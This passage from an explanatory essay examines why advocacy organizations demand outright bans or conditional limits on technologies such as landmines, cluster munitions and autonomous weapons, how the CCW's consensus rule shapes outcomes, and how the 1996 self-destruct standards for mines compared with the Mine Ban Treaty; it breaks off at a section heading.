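# Why advocacy organizations choose between bans and conditional limits on emerging technologies, and how states respond

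## What separates a ban from a conditional limit?

Organizations that consider a technology dangerous usually ask governments to forbid it, halt it for a time, or allow it under conditions. Since the early 1990s, campaigners, scientists and professional bodies have made such demands about landmines, cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets), lasers designed to blind, weapons that select their own targets, human cloning, experiments that make dangerous pathogens worse, and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day). Governments have responded with treaties, national laws and funding rules, though sometimes they have done nothing.

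A ban forbids an activity or object regardless of what precautions anyone takes. A conditional limit allows the activity for those who meet stated requirements, such as holding a licence, passing a test or following a technical standard. Developers can therefore gain permission through better engineering or more careful handling under a conditional limit, but not under a ban.

### The range of demands

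Suppose a company engineers a microbe that eats plastic waste. It could clean up landfills and harbours, but if it spread, it could also eat fishing nets, water pipes and the insulation on cables. A government worried about it would have roughly these options, from the strictest to the loosest.

| Demand | Rule for the microbe | What a company may do by default | Who must prove what | What ends the restriction |
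|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Nobody may make, keep, sell or release it | Nothing | Proof of safety has no effect; opponents of the ban must win a repeal | Repeal, or withdrawal from the treaty |
| Ban on one version or use | Nobody may release it into open water | Anything else, such as running it in sealed tanks | An enforcer must show that a release falls within the ban | Repeal |
| Moratorium (pause) | Nobody may release it for five years | Laboratory work | Nobody until the date; after that, whoever wants more time | The date, or stated conditions |
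| Two-tier rule | No strain that can live in the wild; other strains need a permit | Nothing without a permit | The company must show that its strain belongs in the permitted tier and meets the conditions | Repeal for wild strains, a permit for the others |
| Licence or technical standard | A strain may go on sale if it dies within two days without a special nutrient | Nothing until the strain passes the test | The company must show that the strain passes | Passing the test |
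| Voluntary commitment | Companies promise to test before release | Everything | Critics must show harm, or a broken promise | The company changes its mind |

The order is rough. A ban on some trivial version of the microbe would constrain the company less than a demanding licence would.

Weapons law has a real example of every row, and most are much older than the current debates. The example of a full ban is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Its members may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them (Petrova, *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, 2025). The coalition behind the treaty, the ICBL, wants the same from everyone else. Its *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls for no more mines "by any actor under any circumstances". The ban does not cover mines that a soldier sets off by command or mines meant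 for vehicles. Members can also leave the treaty. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) listed five states in the process of withdrawing (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) and a sixth, Ukraine, trying to suspend the treaty during a war, which the treaty does not permit.

The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is the model for a ban on one version of a technology. It outlawed explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams because they made soldiers' wounds needlessly worse, but it did not restrict heavier shells. A moratorium followed in 1899, when states at The Hague agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. An expiry date shifts the burden of proof to those who want the rule to continue, since they must win agreement again when it lapses.

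Protocol III of 1980, on incendiary weapons, combines a ban with a conditional limit. Petrova describes it as prohibiting air-dropped incendiaries in populated areas while allowing ground-launched ones if the user takes precautions to spare civilians. A condition can also be a technical standard, as in 1907, when states outlawed unanchored contact mines at sea unless the mines became harmless within an hour.

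Voluntary commitments have the least legal force of the options, but they can still be strict enough to forbid a technology entirely. Armed groups take no part in making treaties, so since 2000 the organization Geneva Call has invited them to sign a deed committing them to a total ban on anti-personnel mines, and 54 groups had signed by September 2024. The table only partly captures the difference between how much a rule forbids and how firmly it binds.

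Two further terms apply across the table's categories. A pre-emptive ban is one that states adopt before a technology is in general use. A positive obligation is a duty to do or maintain something, such as keeping human control over a weapon, whereas a prohibition is a duty to refrain from something. The Mine Ban Treaty imposes both kinds of duty. Members must give up mines, and they must also destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for extensions on clearance.

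### Burden of proof and the way out

Evidence about a new technology is usually thin, so much depends on which side has to prove its case. By Petrova's account, landmine campaigners argued that the harm mines did to people far outweighed their military value, and so moved the burden of proof onto governments that wanted to keep them. Those governments now had to show that mines did no serious harm to civilians and that armies could not do without them, not just that mines were useful. Dunworth (2020) argues in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated?* that the 2008 cluster munitions treaty essentially reversed the burden of proof in a similar way through its definition of a cluster munition. Negotiators began from a broad category, and a state that wanted to keep a particular weapon had to argue for excluding it from the ban.

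Environmental lawyers have debated this under the name of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against possible harms without waiting for certainty. In its strong form, the principle requires those who create a risk to prove that it is acceptable. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this gives no guidance, because every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Banning the plastic-eating microbe, for example, would leave the plastic in the harbour, so a strict reading of the principle would forbid the ban as well. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a workable way to protect health and the environment, partly because it requires firms to research the risks of their products. Sunstein's objection seems right about a principle that applies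 to every activity, but it is weaker against a rule that requires proof for one named activity, as governments already do when they license medicines.

Judged by who bears the burden of proof and how the restriction can end, some bans work as conditional limits, and vice versa. The 1907 rule on sea mines was worded as a prohibition, but it worked as a technical standard because a manufacturer with a dependable timer could go on selling mines. Now suppose a government sets a conditional limit under which a company may release a microbe once it proves that no living cell will ever reach the sea. No test can prove that, so in practice the limit is a ban. A moratorium that ends "when the technology is safe" could be either, depending on what counts as safe and who decides.

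Whether a restriction works as a ban or a conditional limit can also change over time. A standard that no laboratory can meet this year may be easy to meet in ten years, and the effective ban then ends without anyone voting to lift it. An organization that objects to a technology on principle therefore has reason to refuse even a condition that looks impossible, and a developer who is confident of eventually meeting the condition has reason to accept it. For any demand, it helps to ask what evidence would end the restriction and whether anybody could produce it.

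### The people who ask, and the law they invoke

Demands for a ban often start with a campaign coalition. Six organizations, among them Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. Coalitions need support from gatekeeper organizations, established bodies whose backing largely decides whether an issue gets a global campaign. The International Committee of the Red Cross came close to that role on landmines. Its surgeons had been treating the wounded for years, and in 1994 its president called a worldwide ban "the only truly effective solution". In UNODA (2019), a collection from the UN's disarmament office, the ICBL's founding coordinator, Jody Williams, counts the Red Cross's decision to support a ban as the movement's second critical element and a core group of sympathetic states as the third. Governments can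 do things that charities cannot, such as hosting a treaty conference or changing their own law first, as Belgium did in March 1995.

Professional and scientific bodies are in a different position because their own members often develop the technology. Besides advising governments, they can restrain colleagues directly through codes of conduct, journals and funding panels. This direct restraint matters more for cloning and pathogen research than it did for mines.

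When the technology is a weapon, all these groups argue from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. They rely mainly on two principles that the International Court of Justice called "cardinal" in its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The first is distinction, which means that states must never target civilians, and so must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. The second forbids causing combatants unnecessary suffering, meaning harm beyond what a legitimate military aim makes unavoidable. Both principles apply to every weapon, including those invented after the rules took shape. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would break the law before they adopt it.

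In a sense, then, every weapon is already under a conditional limit. But in the same opinion, the judges observed that a weapon becomes illegal as such through a specific prohibition, not through the mere lack of an authorization. Weapons are therefore permitted by default, subject to general principles that leave room for argument. Even on nuclear weapons, the judges split seven to seven. The president's casting vote carried a finding that using them would generally be unlawful, but that the court could not say whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake. Much of the reason to seek a specific treaty is that it avoids this kind of argument, at least with the states that join.

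### The CCW and its practice of consensus

The membership and voting rules of the body where states negotiate affect what kind of rule they can agree on. For weapons, the usual body is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty framework whose members meet in Geneva. It had 128 member states in November 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its substantive rules are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by wars.

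By custom, the CCW decides by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any state, which is less than unanimous agreement. A government can let a text through, record its reservations and never join the resulting treaty. It can also stop the text by objecting, and Human Rights Watch (2021) complained that the practice "allows a single country to block a proposal".

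Consensus keeps militarily powerful states involved because nobody can outvote them, and a rule on weapons may change little without those states. But it also weakens the rules. In 1996, CCW states responded to the call for a landmine ban with an amended protocol that outlawed undetectable mines but otherwise set conditions, namely requirements for self-neutralizing mechanisms, records and markings. Canada and its partners then took the full ban to a separate conference, whose rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. They got their ban, but without the United States, Russia or China. Petrova gives a reason to go ahead without such states, noting that before the Second World War states mostly made the laws of war by majority, and that some rules great powers had declined to ratify came to bind them over time as custom.

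In November 2026 the CCW's members met to decide, by consensus, whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. A clear majority wanted binding rules, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafts through the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft wording was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold is a critic of the outcome, but the change in wording is clear. Human Rights Watch (2022) had anticipated this problem and urged states to move the talks to a venue that decides by majority vote.

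### How to tell what states did

A state can endorse a rule and then ignore it, so votes are the weakest kind of evidence about state behavior. In December 1996 the United States proposed a UN resolution in favour of negotiating a landmine ban, and 155 states supported it. The next year the United States walked out of the negotiations, and it has never joined the treaty.

Signatures mean somewhat more, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it or otherwise join. The Marshall Islands was the last signatory to ratify the Mine Ban Treaty, in March 2025, more than 27 years after the signing ceremony. The treaty had 164 other members by then, and Tonga joined that June. National law is better evidence because it gives courts and officials something to enforce. Funding is also better evidence because it shows whether a government pays for things like mine clearance, or for research it says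 it opposes.

The weapons themselves provide another measure. Petrova reports that more than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines; by 2023 only 12 did, and observers believed only five of those were actively making them. Members of the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. States transferred almost no mines to each other from the mid-1990s until November 2024, when the United States decided to send some to Ukraine. Use is the most direct measure, and it does not always match treaty membership. Although the United States was not a member, it had followed the treaty's core rules almost completely until that decision, except for a single mine used in Afghanistan. Petrova attributes this in part to stigmatization, which makes a weapon so disreputable that even states outside a treaty avoid it.

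Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and links the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But the total is a poor guide to what governments did in any one year, because armed groups also lay mines and a mine can kill decades after a war ends.

A destroyed stockpile is stronger evidence of a government's commitment than a signature because destroying weapons costs money and is hard to undo. A government can sign a treaty quickly, perhaps to please an ally or because it never wanted the weapon. The second case is a selection effect, which makes treaties look more powerful than they are. A government that has destroyed its mines must buy or build new ones before it can lay any, even if it leaves the treaty. Cancelling a weapons programme is also hard to undo because the engineers disperse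 and the money goes elsewhere.

Destroyed stockpiles and cancelled programmes are not conclusive evidence that a rule worked. The Mine Ban Treaty relies on annual reports from the states themselves, which campaigners check as best they can, and an army may be glad to scrap mines that were already obsolete. Governments also cancel programmes because of cost overruns and technical failure. Crediting a rule with the result requires some evidence that the government would otherwise have kept the weapon.

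## What explains which demand an organization makes?

Organizations sometimes change their demands, even about a single weapon. In the early 1990s, the leaders of the Red Cross were sceptical of an outright ban on landmines and asked for mines that would self-destruct so they would not endanger civilians after a war. In February 1994 they called for a ban. Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for that ban, but at first it opposed a ban on cluster munitions and wanted a moratorium on making and selling them. A few years later it was campaigning for a complete ban. *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) describes these shifts.

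Political scientists have several theories that bear on the choice between bans and conditions, but they developed most of them to explain why only some dangers prompt a global campaign. The table restates each theory as a prediction about bans and conditions. Several of these predictions go beyond the original theory.

| Explanation | A group asks for a ban when | A group asks for conditions when |
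|---|---|---|
| Features of the technology | The object is easy to recognize and injures people in a distinctive way | The danger lies in a function that many products share |
| Gatekeepers | A ban fits the mandate of the few organizations that others follow | Only conditions fit that mandate |
| Standing and funding | It has few audiences to offend | Governments, companies and donors all listen to it |
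| Careers and networks | Its staff learned their trade on earlier bans | Its staff know the technology from the inside |
| Coalition needs | It wants many unlike groups to sign up | A few experts can do the work |
| Venue and compliance | A majority can adopt the rule | One government can block the rule, or the main users would ignore a ban |
| Beliefs about safe use | It thinks no precaution would be enough | It thinks some precaution would be enough |

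### A framework for comparing campaigns

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) sort most of these factors into three components of campaign strategy. The issue component is how campaigners describe the problem. The actor component covers the organizations they recruit and the governments they lobby or shame. The institution component is their choice of venue, including attempts to change its rules or move to another. Rosert and Sauer used the framework to compare the campaigns on blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. The laser and landmine campaigns, which both ended in bans, had most of the advantages they list, while the autonomous weapons campaign had only some.

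With three cases and many more factors, the comparison cannot show how much each component matters or which combination is enough for success, as they acknowledge. They still conclude that it confirms the components are necessary. This seems too strong, because by their own account states agreed the laser ban at a conventional diplomatic conference, a setting they call "not particularly favorable", after a less concerted campaign than the one on mines.

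The framework also takes a campaign's goal as given and evaluates how likely each strategy is to reach it, so it is better at explaining why a demand fails than why an organization made it. Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners on autonomous weapons to demand a duty to keep human control instead of a ban. Their advice assumes that campaigners are free to pick the demand that suits the technology.

### The technology itself

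Keck and Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) argued that international campaigns do best on issues that involve bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short causal chain from someone's act to the harm. Landmines meet both conditions, since a soldier buries a mine and a child steps on it. Rosert and Sauer add that it helps if the technology forms a recognizable category with characteristic injuries. Mines tear off limbs, and blinding lasers destroy eyes. Autonomy, however, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and a crew may use it for one task and not the next. An autonomous weapon may look like a remotely operated one, and it causes no characteristic injury.

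A ban needs a line between what it forbids and what it allows, so this reasoning predicts that organizations will demand bans on mines and lasers but conditions on autonomy. Yet the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots demanded a ban from its start in 2013. The theory would also predict a demand to ban small arms, since rifles are easy to recognize and gunshot wounds are familiar, but Amnesty International and Oxfam asked for a treaty to regulate transfers of small arms rather than ban the weapons.

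The relevant features are also less fixed than the explanation requires. For most of their history, landmines were weapons "of no particular ill repute", as the political scientist Richard Price put it (quoted in Rosert and Sauer). Armies considered them defensive and indispensable. Campaigners changed that view with casualty data from field hospitals, photographs of amputees and studies that cast doubt on the mines' military value. A technology's features probably explain which demands succeed better than they explain which demands groups make.

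### Gatekeepers

Carpenter's *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) examines both weapons that campaigners had taken up and weapons they had left alone. It compares landmines and blinding lasers, which states had restricted, with depleted uranium ammunition and autonomous weapons, which at the time had no serious prospect of a similar rule. Carpenter attributed much of the difference to decisions inside the best-connected organizations. In a 2012 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she called the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross the single most important variable in whether a weapons campaign becomes prominent. Her 2014 book *"Lost" Causes* also covers failed campaigns, such as the movement against circumcising baby boys, to which human rights organizations have paid little attention.

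Gatekeepers could influence the demand as well as the choice of issue, because they take up causes in a form that suits them. Carpenter notes that Human Rights Watch has to argue from human rights and humanitarian law, and that it has a culture of protecting civilians. Anyone who wants its support therefore has a reason to shape a cause to fit those priorities.

Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, asked practitioners about such decisions in focus groups. The practitioners named five sets of factors, but when they judged particular causes they kept returning to two of them, the features of the issue and relations within their own network. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, practitioners who were asked in general terms said that the concerns of donors, governments and the media mattered more than the merits of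 a problem. But when asked about a specific neglected problem, they called it too controversial, too hard to measure or too much in conflict with causes the network already championed. Campaigners' general accounts of their own motives are evidently not very reliable, which matters for all research of this type.

A gatekeeper's mandate also does not determine whether it will ask for a ban. *Losing Humanity*, published by Human Rights Watch in November 2012, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that human control was essential to protecting civilians. A reader commenting on Carpenter's post objected that this argument supported regulation just as well, since it did not specify how much control humans needed to keep. Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners often use the part of an argument most likely to work on a particular audience and leave out the rest. Carpenter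 may well be right, in which case the choice of a ban is tactical and the organization's mandate does not explain it.

Researchers also disagree about which organizations led and which followed. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter describes years in which the advocacy community virtually ignored calls for a ban on killer robots. Human Rights Watch then published its report, and within a month nine well-known organizations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen instead report that a small organization, Article 36, publicly called for a ban in March 2012, while a memo on the subject was still going around Human Rights Watch "with no particular urgency". Two days before the report came out, seven groups, including these two, agreed to form a coalition. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that Human Rights Watch acted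 when it did to avoid losing control of the issue. The Red Cross had likewise endorsed the landmine ban about 16 months after other organizations founded the campaign for it. If this account is right, the first organization to act sets the demand, and the supposed gatekeepers adopt it.

### Standing and money

*The Authority Trap* (Stroup and Wong, 2017) comes closest to directly predicting which demands an organization makes. It defines authority as the deference an organization gets from audiences such as governments, companies, the public and other campaigners. According to a summary by Political Science Now, the more audiences defer to an organization, the less room it has to propose radical change, because it fears losing them. Leading organizations therefore settle for what Stroup and Wong call "vanilla victories", which offend nobody and change little. Organizations with less standing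 can make radical demands, but they mostly get no response.

The early debate on cluster munitions fits this well. Handicap International suggested a ban as early as 1998, while the better-connected Human Rights Watch pressed for a moratorium. On small arms, Human Rights Watch officials worried about the political damage from seeking a prohibition on transfers amid strong opposition from American gun groups. The Red Cross's initial preference for self-destructing mines also fits.

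The campaign against autonomous weapons does not fit Stroup and Wong's theory, since Human Rights Watch helped lead the demand for a ban on weapons that hardly existed yet. Their list of 14 leading organizations also includes the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which owes its standing to an uncompromising demand. The theory could still hold, because a ban is not always radical. Once many governments favour one, a respected organization risks little by endorsing it. Standing might then affect how soon an organization endorses a ban more than whether it does.

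Money could influence an organization's demands in a similar way. In *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005), Clifford Bob describes local movements competing for the support of a few international organizations that control most of the staff, funds and political access. To win that support, a movement has to present its cause in a form those organizations can use. The international organizations also have their own backers to please. Gent, Crescenzi and colleagues argue that donors, who only want to fund competent organizations, push these organizations into a "reputation trap" in which they must keep producing tangible results and have less effort left for lasting policy change.

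It is hard to tell which demand this pressure favours, because a signed treaty and a safety standard that companies adopt next year are both tangible results. Testing the explanation would require evidence of what particular donors rewarded. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen report that the killer robots campaign was short of money by 2017, but they do not report which demand, if any, its donors preferred.

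### Careers and coalitions

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen put more weight on individuals. They studied six disarmament campaigns, on landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons in populated areas, and autonomous weapons. They mapped the links between member organizations' websites, interviewed people at the best-connected organizations, and traced careers through public profiles on sites like LinkedIn. The same people repeatedly held central positions. Mary Wareham, for example, helped coordinate the landmine campaign, worked on cluster munitions and small arms at Oxfam New Zealand, and later coordinated the killer robots campaign from Human Rights Watch. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash helped shape the strategy on cluster munitions and then founded Article 36.

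Campaigners with this background know how to document civilian suffering and press governments to outlaw its cause. They would have had to argue about degrees of autonomy, programming and military procedure if they had campaigned to regulate autonomous weapons, and roboticists understand those subjects better. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, "We don't do arms control," and they conclude that a ban suited the campaigners' existing skills.

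ICAN, the campaign against nuclear weapons, provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. It began in 2007 with traditional anti-war slogans and criticism of nuclear deterrence. As work on cluster munitions wound down, veterans of that campaign joined ICAN, and it began to describe nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem, much as earlier campaigns had described mines. The timing does not fit the explanation perfectly, because ICAN launched its humanitarian initiative in 2010 and the veterans took seats on its new steering committee only in 2012. More importantly, ICAN had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons from the beginning, so the newcomers changed its arguments but could not have made its demand any stricter.

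The careers explanation fits the small arms campaign less well. Many of the same organizations took part and again centred the campaign on victims' stories, but this time they asked for regulation rather than a ban. Professional habit seems to be a better explanation of how campaigners argue than of what they demand.

There is also some doubt about the contrast between campaigners who wanted a ban and technical experts who wanted regulation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen say the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group founded by four academics, favoured regulation until the disarmament organizations took over the issue. Carpenter says the group had been calling for a ban. If she is right, technical expertise did not lead these academics to prefer regulation to a ban.

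Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also reject the idea that campaigners learned from experience that this approach works. They argue that successive campaigns would then have targeted similar weapons, whereas the targets varied widely. But people often apply a lesson too broadly. Someone who saw the landmine ban succeed might sincerely expect a ban to work on a very different weapon, and would then make the same demand as someone trying to advance their career.

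Like career incentives, the need to build a coalition favors a short demand, because groups with little else in common can sign up to it. The landmine campaign, which asked for one thing, grew to more than a thousand organizations. The groups that founded the small arms network in 1998 had no such shared demand. Some saw small arms as a human rights problem, others as a development problem, and others as a matter of preventing conflict. They also disagreed about the goal, and in 2003 Amnesty and Oxfam set up a separate coalition, without Human Rights Watch, to work for an arms trade treaty.

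That episode supports the idea that detailed demands strain coalitions, though the treaty campaign still went ahead. Bans can divide groups too. A short demand is easy to repeat, but it unites only the groups that already accept it. When Handicap International first suggested banning cluster munitions, three of its partners from the landmine campaign wanted a milder demand.

### Venue and expected compliance

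An organization might also ask for whatever the negotiating forum can agree to. In the CCW, which decides by consensus, that would usually mean conditions. But the landmine campaign kept demanding a ban after the CCW had settled for restrictions, and supporters of a ban then set up separate negotiations that gave full voting rights only to states that explicitly supported one. For autonomous weapons, Rosert and Sauer would rather persuade the CCW to vote by majority than move the negotiations elsewhere.

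Expectations about compliance more visibly affected demands on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch argued at first that it was difficult to press for new rules when many countries using the weapons were not properly applying the existing ones. This is a rare case of an organization giving poor compliance as a reason to ask for less. But poor compliance could also be a reason to ask for a ban, because if armies ignore rules about careful use, it may be simpler to take the weapon away than to write more such rules. Predicting the demand would therefore also require knowing whether the organization thought governments were more likely to break a ban or a limit on use.

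### Beliefs about safe use

The simplest explanation is that organizations' demands are sincere. An organization asks for a precaution if it thinks that precaution would make the technology acceptable, and for a ban if it thinks no precaution would.

The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch took different positions on autonomous weapons at nearly the same time. In September 2011, the Red Cross's president, Jakob Kellenberger, said that the ability of automated systems to tell civilians from combatants would depend on their sensors and programming, and that such systems might cause fewer civilian casualties than conventional weapons. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen read the speech as leaning towards regulation. Fourteen months later, Human Rights Watch argued that machines could not comply with rules that require human judgment, and called for a ban. The organizations' different beliefs about what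 machines could do might explain why their positions differed. Their standing, legal approach, and likely venue cannot, because both had high standing, worked from humanitarian law, and were addressing the same weapons in the same likely venue. The comparison is imperfect because the Red Cross has a tradition of discreet diplomacy, whereas Human Rights Watch pressures governments publicly.

Some of these beliefs depend on the state of engineering. Rosert and Sauer point out that even opponents of autonomous weapons accept that some lawful use may be possible, and that better technology might make these weapons at least as compliant with the law as remotely operated ones. Campaigners who want a ban only because machines cannot identify civilians should switch to demanding conditional limits once machines can, but those who think no machine should ever decide to kill a person have no reason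 to switch. A group's response to better technology would therefore be a good test of whether its stated reason is the real one.

*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2026) offers more recent evidence of how campaigners explain themselves, drawn from interviews with 14 of them. The interviews took place after armies had widely used mines and cluster munitions, five states had left the Mine Ban Treaty, and funding had fallen sharply. The interviewees wanted to stand firm. Some described a moral duty to people caught up in wars. Others said that the treaties had given the world its best guardrails, or that earlier breakthroughs had also come at dark times, such as the cluster munitions treaty after the wars that followed September 11.

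The guide recommends that campaigners adapt mostly in how they make their case and to whom. It suggests linking disarmament to national security, spending less effort on diplomats in Geneva and more on officials in national capitals, and working with businesses and other movements. It comes closest to recommending softer demands when it suggests approaching traditional opponents for "incremental progress on specific issues". It does not compare bans with conditions, but it lists a treaty regulating the arms trade and a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas among the movement's achievements.

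If campaigners simply adjusted their demands to political opportunity, more of the interviewees would probably talk about asking for less. But the interviewees are people who stayed in the movement, and the clinic is part of it, having worked with Human Rights Watch on *Losing Humanity*. The interviewees' answers are good evidence of the reasons campaigners give each other, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a funder or a friendly government offered them a compromise.

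### Telling the explanations apart

For landmines, and for cluster munitions once the campaign was under way, several explanations all predict a demand for a ban. The campaigners had experience with bans or were acquiring it, they wanted a broad coalition, the leading organizations had humanitarian mandates, and many of those involved believed that no precaution would be enough. More cases like these would not show which factor mattered most.

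Small arms and explosive weapons are more useful comparisons, because much the same network used largely the same methods but made softer demands. The campaign on explosive weapons seeks to limit their use in populated areas, and nobody in it proposes to abolish artillery. Campaigners' careers therefore cannot fully explain which demand they make. One likely difference is that almost everyone accepts some uses of rifles and artillery as legitimate. This fits the explanation based on beliefs, but it also fits the one based on venue, because a campaign to outlaw all guns would have had few governments on its side.

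Cases where an organization changes its demand while the technology stays the same can also help test explanations. Neither landmines nor the Red Cross's mandate changed between 1992 and 1994, so neither can explain why the organization came to support a ban. New evidence of harm, the growth of the coalition, or interest from more governments might explain it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require internal documents from the time, like the Human Rights Watch memo on autonomous weapons, because people interviewed decades later may remember having had better reasons than they did. Cloning, pathogen research and frontier AI offer a different comparison, because most of the people making demands about them never worked on a landmine campaign.

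## Why did campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions refuse conditions, and what did the bans achieve?

For 17 years before the Mine Ban Treaty, the international rules on landmines were conditional limits. Campaigners therefore had an existing set of conditions to examine when they asked for a ban, and they watched governments negotiate a second set during the campaign.

### The conditions that came first

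Armies had mostly used anti-personnel mines to protect perimeters until they learned to scatter them from aircraft and artillery. The results in South-East Asia alarmed the Red Cross, and partly in response states included a protocol on mines, Protocol II, in the CCW of 1980. It required armies to record the minefields they planned in advance, restricted mines in towns away from the fighting, and allowed scattered mines only around military targets. Jody Williams complains in UNODA's collection that it restricted mines only "where feasible" and so put the needs of armies ahead of those of civilians.

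The protocol did not stop the spread of mines. Goose (1996), in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines*, estimated that armies and rebels laid 65 million new ones in the decade after it took effect in 1983. Goose, who ran the arms programme at Human Rights Watch, called the rules "completely ineffective". They were weak, but they had also hardly been tried. Only 50 states had joined the convention by 1995, the protocol did not cover civil wars, where most of the mines were being laid, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The record to 1993 shows that a narrow rule without enforcement failed, but this does not prove the campaigners' claim that conditions could not work.

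The stricter version that CCW states agreed, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, covers civil wars as well as wars between states. Anti-personnel mines must give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as eight grams of iron, and manufacturers must mark new mines with the country, date and batch. Scattered anti-personnel mines must self-destruct, with a backup that disables any that fail. Hand-laid mines must either meet the same standard or stay inside a marked, fenced and guarded area, which the army has to clear before it leaves.

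Under the Technical Annex, no more than 10% of mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work by day 120. The second limit relies on a backup, typically a battery that runs flat. If an army scatters 100,000 mines that only just comply, up to 10,000 could remain on day 31, possibly all of them live. The backup then has to disable 99 of every 100 of those mines by day 120, which leaves up to 100 working mines and another 9,900 that no longer function but still contain explosive.

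An old-fashioned mine can stay live for decades, so the new standard was a large improvement in theory. Goose cites a UN estimate that combatants were laying about 2.5 million mines a year. If all of them had met the standard, about 2,500 a year would still have worked four months after they were laid.

The United States, which led the push for this standard, considered it the realistic way to protect civilians. Cyrus Vance, who headed the American delegation at a 1995 meeting on mine clearance, said that most countries did not want a ban and that one was impossible. *Toward a global ban on landmines*, published that year in the Red Cross's journal, also describes a letter in which two American cabinet secretaries warned Congress against outlawing production at home, because they thought it would weaken their position in talks with the countries whose cooperation a control regime needed.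 The article reports that Alliant Techsystems, a mine manufacturer, was also lobbying for self-destructing mines. The company stood to benefit from a rule that would make its competitors' cheap mines illegal, though this does not mean the calculations behind the standard were wrong.

### Why campaigners thought the standard was not enough

The standard did not protect civilians who stepped on a mine in the first month. It also left more clearance work than the figure of 100 suggests. A farmer or a deminer cannot tell by looking which of the 10,000 remaining mines are live, so deminers have to clear all of them as if they were live before anyone can plough the field.

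The exceptions mattered as much as the numbers. Old mines with no timer stayed legal inside fenced, guarded areas, and an army that lost such an area to an enemy attack did not have to maintain the fence or clear the mines until it recaptured the ground. The army that captured it had to keep civilians out only as far as was feasible. Fences were therefore least certain to be maintained when an enemy attacked, which is the situation for which armies lay mines. States could also delay applying the self-destruction rules to mines they already owned, and the detectability rule to older ones, for up to nine years. China, Pakistan and Russia all took extra time.

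Compliance would also have been hard to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, a tester has to leave about 3,000 mines for that long and find that none still works. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would still contain no working mines about 5% of the time. A total ban on possession needs no such test, because a single mine in an army's warehouse is a violation unless the army has declared it for training. Goose similarly argued that a flat ban would be easier to follow, monitor and enforce than "a patchwork of restrictions".

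He had also watched governments weaken the numerical standards for self-destruction. The table applies the standards he describes, and the one states finally adopted, to the same 100,000 mines.

| Stage of the talks | Time to self-destruct | Failures allowed | Mines that may remain at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Vienna conference of 1995 | 7 to 90 days | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Emerging consensus at Vienna | 30 days | 1 in 20 | 5,000 |
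| Adopted in May 1996 | 30 days | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |

The backup requirement makes up for much of this by day 120. Russia also had to accept a nine-year delay instead of the 15 years it wanted. Still, the number of mines allowed to survive their first deadline rose a hundredfold. Most campaigners did not lobby on these details because that would have implied they accepted the continued use of mines. Their position stayed consistent, but the people who cared most about civilians had little say over a rule that has applied to several major armies ever since.

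Their deeper objection was that conditions would leave mines as legitimate weapons. Goose expected governments to protect their own stocks as long as they saw mines that way, whatever they said in public. At Vienna, governments had praised humanitarian goals in open session, then argued about military needs in closed meetings. Goose thought only a complete prohibition would stigmatize those who kept making and using mines, and he took the deadlock at Vienna as further proof. He drew that conclusion from the deadlock too soon, because states broke it six months later. However, the rule they agreed on did little to change his mind.

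### From field hospitals to Ottawa

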